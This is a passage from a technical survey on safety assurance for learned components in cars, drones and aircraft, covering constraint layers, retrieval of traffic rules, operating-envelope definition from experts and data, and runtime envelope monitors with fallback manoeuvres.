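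When Konathala and colleagues trained a network with the layer and then removed it, the network did about as well as one trained without it. It had evidently come to depend on the layer instead of learning the rules. Adding the layer only after training worked almost as well as using it throughout, with 78.3% against 78.7% of paths optimal on smaller maps. This is useful for a company that wants to add rules to a detector it can't retrain. However, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *CAffNet* that correcting outputs only after training may give worse results, and they train their own layer together with the network.

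Some outputs are numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle. For these, Zhao and colleagues handle rules that are linear in the outputs. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear rules by adjusting the output in small steps until the violation is as small as the developer requires. This is guaranteed only if the rules meet certain mathematical conditions. A safety filter does something similar for physical actions, but it must also predict where an action will lead.

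All these guarantees are relative to the rules, and the rules can conflict. Konathala and colleagues' software raises a flag if no output could satisfy them all, but many conflicts arise only in some scenes. For example, two invented rules might be "if the light is red, stop" and "if an ambulance is behind, move out of its way, so do not stop". Most scenes don't contain both a red light and an ambulance, so the rules are usually compatible. When a scene does contain both, the only outputs that satisfy both rules are those that say the light isn't red or there is no ambulance. A layer that settles "red" first will therefore report that there is no ambulance, changing the description of the world to fit rules that were meant to govern the action.

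Writing the rules takes a lot of work, and Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested whether language models can write them from an English description. They trained networks with the generated rules on 18 tasks and compared them with networks that used the correct rules. The largest of three language models produced usable rules for every task, and these were usually exactly right. The driving rules of ROAD-R were harder to generate. Two of the models produced nothing usable, and with the third model's rules the F1 score fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Errors in the rules may not fully explain the drop, because the score fell by just as much on a logic puzzle for which the generated rules were correct.

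The smallest model failed more clearly on another puzzle. Its rules allowed only 2% of the valid answers, and the score fell from 0.81 to 0.70. When a rule wrongly excludes an answer, a constraint layer gives that answer probability zero, whatever the evidence in the image. A rule that allows too much does less harm, because the network can still learn from the data which answers are unlikely.

### Retrieving traffic knowledge

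Traffic law and driving manuals are too long to turn into constraints by hand, but a system can search them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages related to the current question and adds them to a language model's input. Driving systems usually use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

*SafeDriveRAG* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2025) turns traffic laws, driving guides and accident manuals into a knowledge graph, a network whose linked nodes are pictures, passages of text, and things mentioned in the documents. The vision-language model first extracts keywords from the question. The software then finds matching nodes, follows their links for a few steps, ranks what it reaches, and passes the best five items and three passages to the model.

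Ye and colleagues tested five small models, each with at most 7 billion parameters so that it could run in a car, on a collection of 228,000 questions. Retrieval raised the average score by 14.57 points on general traffic safety, 8.79 on rare situations and 4.73 on videos of accidents. The gain was largest on questions that resemble the documents and smallest on those where the model has to work out what is happening. They suggest that the gain on accidents was also small because video and retrieved text together exceeded what the models could take in. On multiple-choice questions with several correct answers, retrieval lowered the scores of three of the five models.

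The graph itself added little. On a tenth of the general safety questions, ordinary text search scored 60.18 and took 46 seconds, while the graph scored 62.07 and took 884 seconds. All of these results are for answering questions, and a model that can explain right-of-way rules may still not follow them.

A store can also hold recorded experience. *KEPT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves recorded scenes that resemble the last few camera frames, along with the paths the cars then took, and gives them to the model as examples for predicting its own path. The examples help only if the current scene shares whatever made the recorded path safe. A recorded street can look like the current one, for example, even when a child is about to step into only the current one.

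### From related rules to rules that apply

Retrieved rules can also be relevant to a scene without applying to it. A picture of a crossing will bring up rules about pedestrians on crossings even when nobody is crossing. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gap between relevance and applicability, and replaces the search with logical inference. Its store has 177 rules, of which 39 conclude that one road user endangers another. These 39 cover 27 types of risk and average about ten conditions each.

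The system first converts perception output into facts, such as the position and speed of each vehicle. A reasoning program then applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. In one scene, a vehicle ahead that hid a pedestrian from view braked suddenly. The facts included no visible reason for the braking, so the program derived that something hidden might be crossing in front of that vehicle and that the system's own car was at risk. The vision-language model received this conclusion as text and chose to brake hard. When a keyword search replaced the reasoning program, the same model received rules about pedestrians lying in the road or crossing directly ahead, and braked gently.

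Liu and colleagues used the program's conclusions to grade two search methods. When the keyword search returned five rules, it found 18% of the risk rules that applied, and 11% of its results were applicable. When it returned 16, it found 66% of the applicable rules, but only 8% of its results applied. A search through text did worse at 16 rules, finding 34% of the applicable rules, with 4% of its results applicable. These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat. The search always returns something, so in a scene without any risk, all of its results count as inapplicable. The program also scores 100% by definition, because its own conclusions are the standard of comparison.

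The better evidence is what happened to the planned paths in 387 test scenes, with the same models and camera images throughout.

| Information about risks | Overall score | Collision score | Average distance from the recorded path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55 | 86.22 | 1.700 |
| 16 rules found by keyword | 62.88 | 87.53 | 1.644 |
| Only the rules that apply | 62.68 | 89.11 | 1.718 |
| The rules that apply, and who endangers whom | 64.18 | 90.29 | 1.728 |

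The collision score, which measures how well the car avoids collisions that would be its own fault, was 2.76 points higher than with the keyword search. That is about eleven of the 387 scenes if each counts as a success or a failure. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Choosing the applicable rules was not enough to beat the keyword search on the overall score; the system also needed the specific conclusions about who endangers whom.

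The inference depends on perception supplying correct facts. If perception gets each of ten conditions right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, a rule that needs all ten and should fire will do so only 82% of the time. At 95% per condition, it fires 60% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because several conditions often concern the same vehicle, so missing one vehicle can disable many rules at once. When a rule fails to fire, or a danger falls outside the program's 27 types, the planner receives no warning, just as it would on an empty road.

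### Interfaces that can report "unknown"

The facts in Liu and colleagues' system are an example of a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle, their properties and their relations. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing safety engineering on such descriptions for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as language and vision-language models. The descriptions contain the objects and distances that safety requirements refer to, whereas a neural network works with pixels and internal numbers. Engineers cannot formally verify a large model as a whole, but they can verify a planner that reasons about facts such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead".

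Zheng and colleagues call their proposal the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. It has three parts, each of which uses the same symbolic descriptions:

- an architecture in which foundation models help to build the world model and propose plans, but do not control the vehicle directly;
- testing, which looks for failures in scenarios generated from the specifications;
- formal verification of the parts and interfaces that are simple enough, which also yields monitors and limits for use in operation.

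Below these, a runtime layer monitors the learned controller and switches to a verified one when needed. Foundation models may also draft specifications, but other tools have to check the drafts. Bortolotti and colleagues' results with the driving rules suggest why this is necessary. Zheng and colleagues present the stack as a research agenda and report no experiment with it as a whole.

Their most concrete demand is that perception pass more than a label such as "pedestrian" to reasoning. The message should also give the position and its units, the time for which it is valid, the uncertainty, the evidence, and the conditions in which the detector is expected to be reliable. A contract records the component's assumptions, such as a clean lens or daylight, and the requirements its outputs should meet when those assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the uncertainty is too large, or the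 outputs contradict each other, the component should report "unknown".

Suppose a parked van hides half of a pedestrian crossing. A detector that can only list the objects it detects reports no pedestrian, and a planner with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian on the crossing" drives on. If the detector can also report that half of the crossing is unknown, engineers can write the rule "slow down unless the crossing is known to be clear". The planner can then respond to the missing information, because the detector's output distinguishes a hidden area from an empty one.

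If a detector labels a traffic light both red and green, a constraint layer picks one colour and passes it on without flagging the contradiction. Zheng and colleagues would instead have the detector report the colour as unknown. This preserves evidence of the error, but it is practical only if contradictions are rare, and the detectors tested on ROAD-R would have reported "unknown" more than 90% of the time.

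Reporting "unknown" when appropriate also requires a component to estimate its own uncertainty correctly, and an overconfident detector underestimates it. If the detector misses a pedestrian in plain view and reports a clear crossing, the report breaks no rule, and a formally verified planner will correctly conclude from it that the car can go. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors inevitably pass into the symbols, so they advise against treating the world model as the truth.

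## Defining the operating envelope

The operating envelope lists the assumptions behind a learned component's use as a whole, just as a perception component's contract lists the assumptions behind its outputs, such as daylight or a clean lens. Engineers have to write the envelope precisely enough that a tester, a pilot or a computer can decide whether a situation is inside it.

### Parameters, ranges and dependencies

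An envelope usually starts as a list of parameters, each with a permitted range. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups: the surroundings (air temperature, rain, brightness), the aircraft's own operation (altitude, speed, pitch angle) and the health of the system, such as whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails. OpenODD, a car-industry format readable by both people and software, groups them into scenery, environment and moving objects instead. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that OpenODD users also choose whether conditions missing from the list fall outside the envelope (restrictive mode) or inside it (permissive mode). For example, a delivery robot whose list omits tunnels may enter one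 only in permissive mode.

Ranges alone permit too much, because the safe range of one parameter often depends on another. Suppose a car reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s². From a speed of *v* metres per second it stops within *v* + *v*²/14 metres, so it should drive only as fast as

*v* + *v*²/14 ≤ visibility

To be able to stop within the distance it can see, the car can drive at about 31 m/s with 100 metres of visibility, 20 m/s with 50 metres, and 11 m/s with 20 metres. Two separate ranges, "speed up to 31 m/s" and "visibility of at least 20 metres", would let it drive at 31 m/s with only 20 metres of visibility, although it needs 100 metres to stop. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) call the list of ranges the envelope's taxonomy and the dependencies between them its ontology.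 They consider the dependencies much harder to write down in advance, especially those that involve weather. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly criticises lists arranged as trees and recommends formal descriptions that can also express how objects relate to each other.

Experts need a way to find the parameters. For an automated parking system, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from the abilities the system needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and identifies what each one depends on, such as enough light. It then uses fault trees, which trace an accident back to the events that could cause it, and links those events to operating conditions. This gives a reason for including each parameter, which makes it easier to judge whether it can be safely removed.

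### From the vehicle to the model

Limits for a whole vehicle often need changing before they fit the model inside it. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component used during take-off, whose envelope covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). Engineers have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they start the model's envelope at 0 feet, and the component needs another way to handle the few airports below that. The upper speed limit may also be too low if the engineers forgot about heavy cargo aircraft, which can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off and might extend the range pilots actually use to Mach 0.5.

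Poor model performance can also shrink the envelope. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. Its designers may exclude parts of the parameter ranges where data are thin or the model behaves poorly. The component has to mark its output as invalid when the inputs fall outside the remaining ranges.

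A camera-based model receives pixels instead of positions and weather reports, so its operating limits must also be translated into properties of the image. For the runway detector, Cappi and colleagues start with geometry. If a camera has a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a 45-metre-wide runway seen from 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) is about 1,000 × 45 / 5,556 ≈ 8 pixels wide. If the aircraft is 4° to one side and its nose points another 10° away from the runway, the runway appears 14° off the camera's axis, or about 1,000 × tan 14° ≈ 249 pixels from the middle of the image. Limits on the aircraft's position and angles become limits on the runway's size and place in the image, which engineers can check in a set of training images.

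Other conditions have no such formula. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating weather into ranges of contrast and brightness, but they add that engineers must justify the translation. It is certainly a loose one, since fog and a dusty lens can both reduce contrast. For the content of the image, they ask experts to sort visible features into four lists:

- features that make something a runway, such as its four-sided shape and main markings;
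- features that may help but that the detector must be able to do without, such as a control tower or tyre marks;
- features that should make no difference, such as the colour of the surrounding land;
- features that point to something else, such as the cars and central divider of a motorway.

The lists also depend on distance, because the markings that distinguish a runway from a motorway are invisible from far away.

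The envelope also depends on practical limits. Cappi and colleagues generated their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the whole landing system to clear daylight. They later added a flight simulator that can vary the weather, which made the restriction unnecessary. A pilot reading the original envelope could easily have mistaken this limit of the image generator for a finding about the detector.

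### Too many combinations to test

Ten parameters with five bands each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one simulated scenario per second, testing each combination once takes 113 days. With twenty parameters it takes about three million years.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the number of parameter combinations manageable for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. VerticalCAS has only five parameters: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. The bands that Stefani and colleagues chose for these parameters give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

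They first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 combinations. They then removed those that could not physically end in a near collision, which means coming within 100 feet vertically. The aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left, an altitude difference above roughly 100 + 10 × 53 = 630 feet needs no test. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. Their existing 1.97 million records of simulated flight covered 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The software lists the others so that engineers can turn them into new tests.

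The physical argument about altitude is convincing but accounts for little of the reduction. Fixing two parameters removed 99.7% of the combinations, and the resulting tests cannot show what happens when the other aircraft climbs or descends. Excluding aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable for this system, because wrong advice could send them back towards each other. Full coverage would mean only that each combination contained at least one scenario. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a region was tested, not that the model behaved correctly there.

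### Tables, polytopes and small regions

The choice of representation determines which dependencies an envelope can express.

| Representation | How it describes the envelope | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert table | A range for each parameter, plus rules for some dependencies | Omits whatever the experts did not think of |
| Convex polytope | A region with flat faces, written as linear inequalities | Cannot have holes, dents or separate parts |
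| Sub-envelopes | Many small regions, each with its own limits and tests | Their number grows quickly with the number of parameters |
| Kernels around data | Closeness to recorded conditions | Excludes safe conditions that nobody recorded and includes unsafe ones that somebody did |

A polytope suits the rule about speed and visibility. Straight lines between the three speed limits calculated above lie just below the true curve, so they give a slightly cautious version of the rule. But a polytope is convex, so any condition on a straight line between two permitted conditions is also permitted. For example, a camera might work by day and, with infrared lamps, at night, but suffer from glare at dusk. A convex range of light levels that includes day and night must also include dusk. Engineers can exclude dusk by combining several polytopes.

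Sub-envelopes, also known as micro-ODDs, divide the operating envelope further. A company might test and approve "empty motorway in daylight" and "school street in rain" separately. Each sub-envelope is small enough to examine properly, but someone still has to show that together they cover everything the vehicle will meet.

### An envelope built from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues derive the envelope from records of past operation. Their software, autoSAFE, needs records that count as inside the envelope and can also use records that are known to be outside. It sets some of the inside records aside for later, merges near-duplicates among the rest, and places a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, around each remaining record. With a single parameter, the kernel around record *xᵢ* is

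αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *xᵢ*)² / 2σᵢ²)

This equals 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance, more slowly if the width σᵢ is large. The kernels combine into a single score, the affinity:

α(*x*) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(*x*))

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Two records each fairly close to a condition therefore support it better than either does alone.

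As an invented example, take a camera mounted beside a motor, with good pictures recorded at 2, 4 and 10 thousand revolutions per minute. The software first sets the widths. If *dᵢ* is the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour, *D* is the median of these distances and *N* is the number of records, then

σᵢ² ≈ *D*² · ln *N* · exp(−*dᵢ*/*D*)

Here the distances are 2, 2 and 6, so *D* is 2. The widths are 1.27 for the first two records and 0.47 for the third. The third record is isolated, and it gets a narrow kernel because there is little evidence about the conditions around it.

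At a speed of 3, the first two kernels each contribute 0.73, so the affinity is 1 − 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.93. At 7, midway between the second and third records, the affinity is 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, the envelope includes 3 and excludes 7.

Now suppose the camera's mount resonates at 5 and blurs the picture. Engineers mark a record at 5 as outside and require its affinity to be at most 0.1, but it is currently 0.75. The software picks the kernel that contributes most to the excess, the one around 4, and multiplies its σ² by a fixed factor. It repeats this until no outside record exceeds the limit. With a factor of one half, that takes four rounds.

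| Motor speed (thousand rpm) | Affinity before | Affinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 5 (known to be outside) | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |

The kernel becomes narrower on both sides, so the affinity at 3 also falls, even though nothing is wrong there.

Finally, the software chooses the threshold from the records it set aside. If there are 99 records and engineers accept wrongly excluding 10% of good conditions, it takes the tenth-lowest affinity among them. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold. This guarantee does not limit how many bad conditions are accepted, and it no longer holds if the system is later used differently.

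### How well it reproduced known envelopes

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on simple shapes, using 1,000 records from inside each shape and a threshold of 0.5. They compared the method with the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the records. The scores measure overlap with the true shape, as they do for bounding boxes, and 1 is a perfect match.

| True envelope | Kernels | Convex hull |
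|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 |

The hull does well on the ring only because the hole is small. It still accepts the entire hole, which matters if the hole is the dangerous part. The kernels' errors, by contrast, are mostly along the edges.

autoSAFE's main advantages are that the same records give the same envelope in whatever order they arrive, and that it provably excludes every record marked as outside. Kernel density estimation, an older statistical technique, separated inside from outside conditions slightly better on all four two-dimensional shapes that Christensen and colleagues tried. autoSAFE's threshold also needs careful calibration. On a five-dimensional shape, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 86% of the conditions outside the envelope. In tests that calibrated the threshold on held-out records, including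 tests on this shape, the method excluded at least 93% of outside conditions.

The aviation tests used 622,110 records from a vertical collision-avoidance system and 385,925 from a horizontal one, which advises pilots to turn. Over 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known envelopes. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of good records, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical system's envelope and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's.

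Even these shares overstate how well the method performs. Half of the test conditions were slight variations of recorded ones, and these made up about 63% of the conditions inside the envelope for the vertical system. The method never accepted more than 63% of the conditions inside the envelope, even at the lowest threshold, so it apparently rejected almost every condition drawn at random from the full ranges. Christensen and colleagues explain that the records contain no data from large parts of the envelope, which fits the low coverage that Stefani and colleagues found. Both known envelopes were also plain lists of ranges, which an expert table reproduces exactly.

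The kernels were more useful where the envelope had a hole. In another test, Christensen and colleagues treated the last eight seconds before the closest approach as outside the envelope if the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new conditions from this region, while the kernels accepted 4.2%. The kernels' rate fell to 0.55% after the software received examples from the region labelled as outside the envelope. Most of the improvement came from the shape of the kernels, but the final reduction required someone to know about the danger.

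Christensen and colleagues also prove that the derived envelope approaches the true one as records accumulate. The proof assumes that the records are spread evenly over the true envelope, but real operations concentrate on ordinary conditions, so a million more routine flights may add very little information about the envelope's edges. Experts also need to check details such as how the kernels handle angles, since they treat bearings of 179° and −179° as 358° apart when they differ by only 2°.

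### What an envelope can miss

An envelope can leave out a parameter that matters. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, the list contains altitude and Mach number but not air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model receives an input that looks normal but needs a different response. Checking the listed parameters cannot reveal this, although checking the model's output might catch some of the consequences. Restrictive mode does not help either, because the system can't reject hot air unless something measures the temperature.

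Some of the listed limits cannot be checked. Dario and colleagues, for example, had no weather information for their runway images, so their monitor covered only the aircraft's position and angles, not fog or rain. A measurement can also be plausible but wrong. A scaling error may cause a flight at 20,000 feet to be recorded at 2,000 feet, well inside the take-off envelope. Kaakai and colleagues recommend comparing independent sensors to catch such errors.

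Gaps between tested points are a problem for every representation. If the camera's mount also resonated at 3 thousand revolutions, the adjusted kernels would still give that speed an affinity of 0.74, above the threshold of 0.5, because the pictures at 2 and 4 thousand were fine. A table that permits everything from 2 to 4 thousand would also permit that speed. Narrower bands or more records reduce the risk but require more testing.

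Recorded data show what people did but not whether it was safe. If many drivers go too fast in fog without incident, an envelope derived from their trips will include speeding in fog. It may also exclude emergency manoeuvres that are safe but rare. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat the derived envelope as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case.

An envelope describes the conditions in which engineers intend to use a model, but the model can still be wrong in those conditions. Engineers can reduce these errors by using the model's performance to set the envelope. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) proposes extracting the envelope from quantitative safety specifications for the learned parts, and the helicopter designers cut out regions where their model does badly. This removes conditions with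 many errors, but the model may still be wrong in the remaining ones, for example 1% of the time. Engineers would also have to repeat the measurements whenever they retrain the model.

### Expert definition or data

The strongest reason to have experts define the envelope is that they can exclude a danger before anyone has encountered it. For example, they can rule out landings with ice on the lens without records of any such landing. Experts can also explain each limit, and a pilot can remember a short table of limits. This approach works best when people understand the system well and there are few parameters.

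Data are more useful when the dependencies are too complicated to write down or when an older system has years of records but no proper specification. They can also correct experts' mistakes. For example, flight records would have shown that, contrary to the table, cargo aircraft exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off.

Each approach is weak where the other is strong, so it makes sense for experts to set the outer limits and then compare them with the records. Christensen and colleagues likewise present their method as a supplement to expert work. If the table permits conditions that nobody has recorded, engineers need new tests or a narrower limit. If the records contain conditions that the table forbids, either the table is too strict or people are already using the system outside its envelope, and only someone who understands the system can tell which.

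## Keeping the system inside its envelope

A pilot can compare the actual conditions with the envelope, but this adds to the pilot's workload, and a driverless car has nobody to do it. Engineers therefore use software that measures the conditions, checks them against the limits, warns when they come close to a limit, and restricts or stops the learned component when they cross it. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* gives a simple example of the last step, in which a car that leaves its envelope drives to a nearby roadside parking lot and waits for instructions. This assumes that the car can still drive safely long enough to reach the parking lot.

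### From written limits to a running check

At the German Aerospace Center, Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, turn an envelope into a monitor largely automatically. Engineers enter each parameter and its range in a modelling tool, which exports them as a text file. A second program converts every limit into a condition in RTLola, a language for describing what to look for in a stream of measurements. Such a condition is called a trigger, and the monitor reports a violation whenever it is true. For a drone that may use its person detector only between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, a simplified version looks like this:

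```
input altitude: Float64
trigger altitude < 20.0 "below the envelope"
trigger altitude > 50.0 "above the envelope"
trigger altitude < 25.0 "near the lower limit"
trigger altitude > 45.0 "near the upper limit"
```

At 47 metres only the last trigger fires, as a warning, and at 52 metres the second one fires too. The same specification can check flight logs or run on board during a flight.

Connecting the word "altitude" to a measurement is harder. The drone's log gave altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the envelope uses metres above the ground. If the airfield lies 180 metres above sea level, a drone flying 30 metres above it has a logged altitude of 210,000. Comparing that number with 50 would produce a permanent alarm. Engineers have to find the right column in the log by hand, convert the unit and add 180 metres to each limit. Instead of adjusting the limits, they could subtract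 the take-off altitude from every later reading, but this works only over level ground. Above a 15-metre rise, a drone 30 metres higher than its starting point is only 15 metres from the ground, which is outside its envelope.

Some conditions have no matching measurement. An envelope can exclude cobblestones, for example, but a sensor may not be able to tell them from concrete. Sometimes a definition makes a condition measurable, such as calling rain "light" when the droplet size and the rate of rainfall are both below set values. A weather service can also supply data that the aircraft cannot measure. Torens and colleagues conclude that the system cannot safely use the learned component if nothing can establish whether a condition holds, or if the sensor for it fails. This strict requirement would rule out the runway detector whose monitor had no weather information, unless the pilot took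 responsibility for judging the weather.

They checked their monitors on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737, whose autopilot they set to fly outside the limits. This is a good test of whether the triggers match the envelope, but it cannot reveal a limit set in the wrong place.

### How wide the margin should be

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. With a warning at 45 metres and a limit at 50, a drone climbing at 2 m/s reaches the limit 2.5 seconds after the warning. If the pilot needs four seconds to respond, the margin must be at least 8 metres, plus the height the drone gains before it stops climbing and an allowance for altimeter error. But 8 metres at each end of a 30-metre range leaves only 14 metres in which the drone can fly without a warning, and pilots tend to ignore warnings that are nearly always on.

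Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) note in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for such monitors, gives only general guidance on where to put the thresholds and does not prescribe when or how to switch to a fallback.

The designer also has to decide when the system may use the component again. A drone hovering at 50 metres, with readings that vary by a few centimetres, could switch its detector off and on several times a second. One remedy is to switch the detector off at 50 metres and back on only below 45. A stricter design keeps it off for the rest of the flight after a single violation, but this makes the component almost useless if it often encounters conditions just outside its envelope.

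Fixed limits also treat every point inside the envelope as equally safe. To make warnings more accurate, Sun uses a Bayesian model that combines failure probabilities from earlier tests with the current conditions. A car could warn its driver about a mixture of drizzle and low sun in which its detector had often failed, even though each condition was within its own limit. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the tests, which may contain few examples of the rarest combinations.

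### Continuing in a smaller envelope

A system can degrade even when outside conditions stay the same. *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction* (Colwell, Phan and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a car shrink its envelope rather than stop at every fault, because stopping is dangerous in some places and many faults leave the car able to do most of its work. The car keeps a description of the envelope in its software and updates it to match what the car can currently do. The result is a restricted operational domain, a subset of the full envelope in which the damaged car can still drive safely.

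Their example is a sensor fault that shortens the car's detection range. Such a restriction could use the stopping rule from the previous section. If the fault cuts the range from 100 metres to 50, the envelope's speed limit falls from about 31 to 20 m/s. The car can finish a trip through town, but it may have to leave a motorway where the other traffic is much faster.

When the fault occurs, however, a car travelling at 31 m/s is already outside its new envelope. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 5.5 seconds and about 140 metres to slow to 20 m/s, and until then it cannot stop within the range of its sensors. Braking at 7 m/s² shortens this to 1.6 seconds and 40 metres, but makes a collision from behind more likely. Any restriction to a smaller safe envelope therefore also needs a safe way to reach it.

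The approach also depends on a correct diagnosis. If a film of dirt halves the camera's range and the car's self-test still passes, the speed limit stays at 31 m/s. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell reports implementing the approach on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle. This is evidence that the architecture can be built, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the architecture prevents.

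Later work has linked this idea to the choice of hardware. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that engineers should classify faults by what the car must still do afterwards, instead of by whether it still works. After some faults, the car may have to keep driving with reduced abilities, which requires working steering, brakes and perception for the rest of the trip. After others, it only has to reach a place where it can stop, so it needs them for much less time.

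### A drone test with limits broken on purpose

A flight test at the German Aerospace Center measured how well an envelope monitor performed. Torens and colleagues imagined an air taxi that must not land if anyone is standing on the landing pad. They used a small drone with a downward-facing camera in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people. The learned component was YOLOv7-tiny, a compact neural network that draws boxes around objects. They had trained it on a public collection of aerial photographs of people and on images from their earlier flights.

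The drone itself could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s. The detector had a smaller envelope, which they chose from the available training data and their own judgement:

- an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, since people look too small from higher up;
- a speed of up to 10 m/s, to avoid motion blur;
- a camera angle within 10° of vertical;
- a position inside virtual fences on the airfield, where the background is mostly uniform.

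In October 2022 they flew the same route twelve times.

| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera or other change | Within the limits for altitude, speed and angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 5 m/s | no mannequins | yes |
| 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | none (flight 7 ended early) | yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | none | yes, at the lower limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | none | no |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | none | no |
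| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | none | no |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | tilted 45° forward or backward | no |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | none | no |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | adhesive tape on the lens | yes |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. Torens and colleagues picked 587 at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They measured precision, the share of the detector's boxes that contained a mannequin, and recall, the share of mannequins it found. Boxes counted as correct under the same overlap rule as in ROAD-R.

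| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the envelope | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Over all flights, the detector missed about 335 of the 684 mannequins (49%). Within the envelope, it missed 13%, and only 4% of its boxes were wrong. The limits separate the conditions in which this detector works from those in which it does not.

The size of the improvement depends on how often the aircraft leaves the envelope, and six of the twelve flights broke a limit on purpose. If half of the mannequins were in images from outside the envelope, recall on those images would have been about 0.15. At that recall, if an air taxi in normal service took only 5% of its images outside the envelope, recall without a monitor would be about 0.83, and discarding those images would raise it to 0.87. A test with planned violations cannot measure how often an aircraft would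 stray in service. Precision and recall also don't measure how much availability the system loses when the monitor discards images.

With a recall of 0.87, the detector still misses far too many people to decide on its own whether a landing pad is empty. It processes up to 15 images a second and has several chances to find each person, but if it misses someone because their clothes match the concrete, it will probably miss them in the next image as well. As the tape in flight 12 showed, altitude, speed and angle can all be correct while the picture is badly blurred, so catching that fault requires a check on the image itself.

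The monitor and the detector ran on the same onboard computer, so a failure of that computer would have stopped both. Torens and colleagues say that they left out the independent hardware that certification would require. The monitor also did not control the aircraft. In their design, a warning light tells the pilot that the system is rejecting images, a counter shows how many it rejected in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot decides whether to abort. The camera picture stays on the screen so that the pilot can also look for people. The last protection therefore depends on the pilot noticing the light and inspecting a small moving image during a landing.

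### When stopping or handing over is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is the state that a car should reach, through a minimal risk manoeuvre, after a serious failure. The car-industry standard SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The names are somewhat misleading. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, point out that the smallest available risk may still be unacceptable, and that a car that simply brakes without examining its surroundings has not minimised risk. Some of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. This was unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

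Handing control to a remote operator has a different weakness because the connection can fail. For example, a driverless car might reach a construction site outside its envelope and switch to an operator, who starts to drive it through. If the connection fails halfway, nobody can say what the car will do, because its own software was never designed for construction sites. It might brake as hard as it can, or drive on towards a worker. A second mobile network helps, but the operator's company does not control the radio masts or how many other people are using them.

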